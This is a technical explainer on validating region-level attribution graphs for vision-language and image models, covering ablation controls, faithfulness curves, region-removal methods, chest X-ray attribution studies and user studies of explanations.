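The graph predicts the dog's effect well but underestimates the lead's and overestimates the lawn's. Perhaps the lead's tokens affect how much the model attends to the dog, which a graph with frozen attention can't show. The lawn may matter less than predicted because other regions also show that the scene is outdoors.

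Removing one of the dog's 40 tokens has little effect because the other 39 can make up for it, which is a reason to test the tokens as a group.

Next, the researcher moves the dog's outline to 20 places that miss the dog. The score falls by 0.4 on average and by 0.9 at most, so the size of the hole alone doesn't explain the drop of 4.6. Forty scattered tokens would be a weaker control, because each would still have intact neighbours with similar content. When the outline moves by only one token, the drop is still 4.3, so the test supports the dog's approximate location but not its exact border. To test the partition as a whole, the researcher can compare its average prediction error with that of random partitions with the same region sizes. If the errors are similar, object outlines may make the graph easier to read but don't make it more accurate.

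For the swap, the researcher uses a second photograph with a cat in the dog's place and exactly the same background. Its score is −7. Copying the cat's tokens over the dog's where they enter the language model changes the score from 8 to −4, which is 12 of the 15 points between the photographs. Copying only the background tokens instead changes it from 8 to 6. The background pixels are identical, so those 2 points must come from information about the animal that the encoder moved into the background tokens. Ablating the background couldn't show this, because it would remove the lawn along with the information about the animal. The test requires counting tokens on the animal's border as part of the animal, since their pixels differ between the photographs.

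Splitting the dog's region into head and body gives predicted contributions of 7 and −2, respectively. Ablating the head lowers the score by 6.3, and ablating the body raises it by 1.2. The region as a whole still supports "dog", but the body lowers the score for that answer.

For the last test, faithfulness is

F(C) = [score(C) − score(nothing)] / [score(everything) − score(nothing)]

where C is the part of the model that the researcher leaves intact. For simplicity, the circuits here contain all the nodes and edges of the listed regions:

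| Regions kept | Share of image tokens (%) | Score | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 16 | 5.2 | 0.65 |
| Dog and lawn | 55 | 5.5 | 0.69 |
| Dog and lead | 18 | 7.2 | 0.90 |
| Dog, lead and lawn | 57 | 7.6 | 0.95 |
| All | 100 | 8.0 | 1.00 |

If the analyst had pruned every region with a predicted contribution below 1, the graph would have kept the lawn but dropped the lead. The low faithfulness of "dog and lawn" shows that this would have been a mistake. Comparing the grouped graph with an ungrouped circuit of the same size would also show how much the grouping reduces faithfulness.

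### A faithfulness curve for a real picture

*Matryoshka attribution* plots such a curve for its picture of a dog and a cat, although the model is an image classifier and the units are 196 single patches. The classifier gives the dog breed basenji a logit of 8.14 and Siamese cat 7.59, and the score is the difference, 0.55. Removing a patch means filling it with its own mean colour. When every patch is removed this way, the picture looks pixelated and the two logits differ by no more than 0.01.

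The method learns one importance score per patch. At each of 2,000 training steps, it picks a random number k, keeps roughly the k highest-scoring patches sharp and pixelates the rest. It then adjusts the scores to preserve the preference for the dog. Because k keeps changing, a single ranking should work for any number of sharp patches. The researchers test this ranking with a sufficiency curve, which shows how much of the classifier's score returns as they restore patches in order of importance. With about four patches (2 per cent) sharp, the classifier's top class was already basenji. The dog's face and paws scored highest, and the cat's face and ears scored lowest.

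The ranking also had the largest area under the curve of any method compared, but the researchers had trained it for this objective on the same picture. They conclude only that the algorithm also works on a vision model. An object-level graph could not match a circuit of four patches, because the smallest node that contains the dog's face may be the whole dog.

In the example, faithfulness can also rise above 1 because the cat's patches count against "basenji". Pixelating them might raise the difference from 0.55 to, say, 2.2, which gives a faithfulness of 4. According to the paper, such high values in text circuits can offset poor results at other sizes when the scores are averaged, and a linear size axis gives most of the weight to large circuits. Even a random ranking scores about 0.25, because its faithfulness rises from 0 to 1 over the second half of the axis. The paper therefore adds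 a measure that uses a logarithmic axis and counts how often the right answer still scores higher than the wrong one. For a region graph, publishing the whole curve is safest.

### Ways of removing a region

All of these tests depend on how the researcher removes or replaces a region, and every common method can mislead:

| Method | What it does | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Zeroing | Turns pixels black or sets token vectors to zero | The input is unlike the training data, so the model may react to the hole itself |
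| Mean colour | Fills the region or each patch with its average colour | Colour remains, and a hole in the object's shape leaves a silhouette |
| Blur | Smooths away fine detail | Colour and rough shape remain |
| Attention masking | Stops other tokens from reading the region's tokens | Copies elsewhere remain, and other tokens gain attention |
| Inpainting | Fills the hole with plausible generated content | The editor may change other things or add new evidence |
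| Matched image | Puts a different object in the same scene | Evidence common to both objects goes undetected |

Mean colour is a poor choice for questions about colour, because a pixelated picture may be neutral between a basenji and a Siamese cat but still show that the dog is brown. Blur and mean colour can also lead to different conclusions about the same model. Tomczyk and colleagues measured leakage in PDiscoFormer, a classifier that assigns evidence to the parts of a bird. Removing the other parts changed 43 per cent of a part's evidence when the gaps were filled with the mean colour, and 21 per cent when they were blurred. When the part itself was removed, the mean colour gave the lower figure, with 66 per cent of the evidence remaining, compared with 108 per cent for blur.

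Masking attention to one group of patches increases the attention on everything else, because attention weights must add up to one. If a text token gives 0.6 of its attention to the dog, 0.3 to the lawn and 0.1 to other text, masking the dog raises the lawn to 0.75 and the text to 0.25. The measured effect then combines the loss of the dog with a stronger influence from the lawn and the text. Zeroing the vectors that attention copies from the dog, without changing the weights, would avoid this.

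Inpainting produces more natural pictures, but the edits need to be checked. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) uses one model to choose a small object and another to erase it. Software then rejects an edit if it changes more than 20 per cent of the pixels or if less than half of the changed area belongs to the object. Only 35.5 per cent of the candidates from one dataset and 41.1 per cent from the other passed, so the results apply to objects that are fairly easy to erase. In a manual check of 141 examples, 87.9 per cent had a correct edit and description.

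As a control, the researchers asked the editor to reproduce 500 pictures without removing anything. They tested the vision-language model Qwen3.5-9B on both versions:

| Mode | Answers changed by reproduction alone (%) | Answers changed by object removal (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer first, then explain | 3.6 | 9.4 |
| Reason first, then answer | 8.0 | 13.8 |

Object removal clearly has an effect of its own, but the rate for reproduction alone is more than a third of the rate for removal in the first mode and more than half in the second. Without this control, a researcher might attribute all the changes to the missing object.

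The paper also shows why measuring probabilities is better than counting changed answers. It tests whether a model's explanation mentions the erased object when the object mattered. A score that counts a failure only when the answer changes was above 0.85 for every model, because most answers stayed the same and so couldn't count as failures. A score based on shifts in probability separated the two modes much more clearly. A grouped graph could look equally good if a researcher checked only whether it predicts the final answer after each ablation.

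A practical choice is to use two methods with different weaknesses, such as attention masking and inpainting. If both give a similar effect for the dog, the effect is unlikely to come from the leaked copies or the editor's mistakes. If the effects differ, the difference may be a sign of leakage, since inpainting changes the picture before the encoder can spread the information.

### Edited chest X-rays

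Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, used inpainting to decide which test cases to trust. They asked six vision-language models, including Gemma 3 4B, whether an X-ray showed a particular finding, and experts had already drawn boxes around the evidence. A case had to pass three checks:

- The model answers the original question correctly.
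- The answer changes when RadEdit, an editor for X-rays, removes the finding from the expert's box.
- The answer stays the same when RadEdit changes the area outside the box.

The filter left 3,940 cases across all models and two answering modes. Only 2.3 per cent of cases passed for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 4.9 per cent for a version trained on medical data. The filter also favours region explanations, because it excludes cases in which the evidence lies partly outside the box.

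Even on these cases, 11 existing attribution methods often missed the box or highlighted too much. On one dataset, a method that combines gradients with attention had the best overlap of the 11, at 39.2 per cent, but it highlighted nearly everything, with a recall of 99.9 per cent and a precision of 39.3 per cent. Overlap alone can reward a large region, so precision matters too.

Xiong and colleagues' method, MedFocus, ablates 11 anatomical regions, such as the left lung, and a few combinations chosen in advance, such as both lungs. For each, it adds up the drops in log-probability over the words of the model's original answer and ignores any increases. The region with the largest total becomes the explanation. If no ablation lowers the answer's relative probability below 75 per cent, the method returns the whole image. Ignoring increases suits a search for supporting evidence, but a circuit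 graph also needs the regions that make the answer less likely.

They compared four ways of removing a region by how well the chosen region overlapped the expert's box:

| Area removed | Filled with black (%) | Filled by RadEdit (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact outline | 33.8 | 32.7 |
| Bounding box | 37.9 | 32.3 |

Black boxes did best, which is a little surprising because the test cases were selected using RadEdit. A box removes more of the surroundings than an exact outline does and leaves no silhouette, and either difference could explain why it did better. But the comparison measures how often each method finds the expert's box, not how accurately it measures a region's effect. Black also isn't neutral on an X-ray, where it normally means air.

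Xiong and colleagues also report that blacking out the region MedFocus selects lowers the answer's probability far more than blacking out a separate region of the same size. This is the right kind of control, but it favors the selected region because MedFocus chose it for its large effect. Selecting regions with one removal method and testing them with another would make the comparison fairer. The study scores regions without tracing connections between them, so it supports the node tests but not the edges of a graph.

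### What the tests on Gemma show

Damianos and colleagues tested patch scores from transcoders on Gemma 3 4B. For a word y in a caption, the score of a patch p is

S(p) = Σ_ℓ Σ_i f_i(ℓ, p) · [d_i(ℓ) · ∇y]

where f is the activation of feature i in layer ℓ, d is the direction it writes, and ∇y is the gradient of the word's logit with respect to the MLP output. Because each patch gets one signed total, contributions with opposite signs can cancel, and a patch with an essential feature may not be among the first to go.

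They zeroed the top 1, 5 or 10 patches for nouns and adjectives in captions of photographs from the Flickr30K dataset. In the examples they show, patches chosen with transcoders generally look more relevant than patches chosen with sparse autoencoders, and zeroing them lowers the word's probability more. They give no average over the dataset, so the size of a typical effect is unknown.

The control with questions such as "What is 20 + 30?" also consists of examples. It suggests that zeroing ten patches doesn't disrupt the model in general, but it can't show that the chosen patches are special, because zeroing any ten should leave such answers unaffected. Testing that would require zeroing ten random patches, or ten adjacent ones, while the model describes the picture.

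Besides the transcoders' reconstruction error, the paper reports aggregate results from 150 answers about pictures, 100 of which GPT-5 labeled as containing hallucinations. A classifier using only five properties of each circuit graph distinguished hallucinations from correct answers with an AUC of 0.68, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. One property was the average distance between tokens on a path, which was 64.5 for hallucinations and 69.6 for correct answers. Merging tokens into regions would change this property, so an analyst could also check whether grouping removes the difference between hallucinations and correct answers.

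Yang and colleagues come closer to testing supernodes by replacing Mars features with Earth features. They took both sets from circuits for the unfinished prompt "This is the planet", one traced with a picture of Mars and the other with a picture of Earth. When they made the swap in the middle layers of the Mars run, the later features and the answer both changed to Earth. This is good evidence that, in the replacement model, the group of Mars features affects the answer in the way its label suggests.

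The experiment by Yang and colleagues is weak evidence about spatial groups because they chose the features by concept, not by location. A picture of a planet probably contains little else, so a group based on the concept would be hard to tell apart from one based on the outline. A better test would show the model a picture with Mars on the left and Earth on the right and ask which planet is on the left. The researcher would then replace all activations at the left planet's tokens with those from a picture that has Venus there. If the region is a good node, the answer should change to "Venus", while the answer about the right planet should stay the same. As a control, the researcher would apply the same replacement to an empty patch of sky. Even a successful swap would not reveal features that the planets share, such as those that make the model name a planet at all.

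### How many runs does grouping save?

With 16 groups, testing every group and every pair of groups takes 16 + 120 = 136 runs of the model. Testing the 256 tokens individually and in pairs takes 32,896 runs, about 240 times as many. If each run took one second, the group tests would take a little over two minutes and the token tests about nine hours.

The controls offset some of this saving. Twenty shifted outlines for each group add 320 runs, splitting each group in two adds 32, and ablating every token once adds 256. This brings the total to 744, still less than 3 per cent of the token-level figure. The runs must be repeated for each further removal method. Pairwise tests of groups can't show which tokens inside two groups interact, so a surprising pair may need to be examined at the token level.

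With sixteen groups, an analyst can test every combination in 2^16 = 65,536 runs. In the comparison of methods in *Matryoshka attribution*, KernelSHAP used exactly that many combinations of patches and took about 55 seconds on the image classifier. At one second per run, a larger model would need about 18 hours. Testing 256 tokens separately would require 2^256 runs, too many for any computer to finish. Exhaustive testing of the groups would reveal interactions among three or more regions, which single and pairwise ablations can miss. MedFocus needs fewer runs because it tests only combinations that make clinical sense. An analyst could likewise test the dog with its lead and skip unlikely pairs.

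### Do people read grouped graphs better?

No published user study seems to have compared a graph of 16 named regions with one of thousands of patch nodes, though the smaller graph looks easier to read. Tomczyk and colleagues cite a finding that fewer than 1 per cent of papers on explainable AI test their explanations on people. Their pilot with 33 participants gives some indirect evidence. Participants saw explanations that four methods produced for bird classifications, picked the true species from four candidates, predicted the model's decision, and rated their confidence.

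| Explanation | Picked the true species (%) | Predicted the model's decision (%) | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM (heat map) | 40.4 | 38.4 | 2.70 | 2.34 |
| ProtoViT | 39.4 | 46.5 | 2.51 | 2.42 |
| PDiscoFormer | 25.3 | 33.3 | 2.40 | 2.54 |
| IsoPartFormer | 43.4 | 51.5 | 2.95 | 2.32 |

IsoPartFormer, whose explanations consist of a few isolated parts and the links between them, did best on both tasks. But the percentages are consistent with 99 answers per method, or three per participant, so its lead over the heat map in picking the species would be only about three answers. The only significant difference Tomczyk and colleagues report is with PDiscoFormer. The explanations also came from different models, so the study can't separate the benefit of grouping from that of a more accurate or less leaky classifier.

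PDiscoFormer also divides the bird into parts, but its users identified the species no better than by guessing and were slightly more confident when they were wrong. Familiar regions therefore don't guarantee a useful explanation, and a neat graph with a node called "dog" might raise readers' confidence more than their understanding.

A direct study could give half the participants a grouped graph and the other half the detailed graph for the same picture and model. The participants would predict how the answer changes when a researcher removes the dog, the lead or only the dog's head, and the researcher would compare their predictions with the measured effects. Also recording time and confidence would show whether grouping helps people understand the model or only helps them reach an answer sooner. The questions should include cases in which the grouped graph is wrong, such as the lead in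 the invented example, to test whether participants notice its limits.
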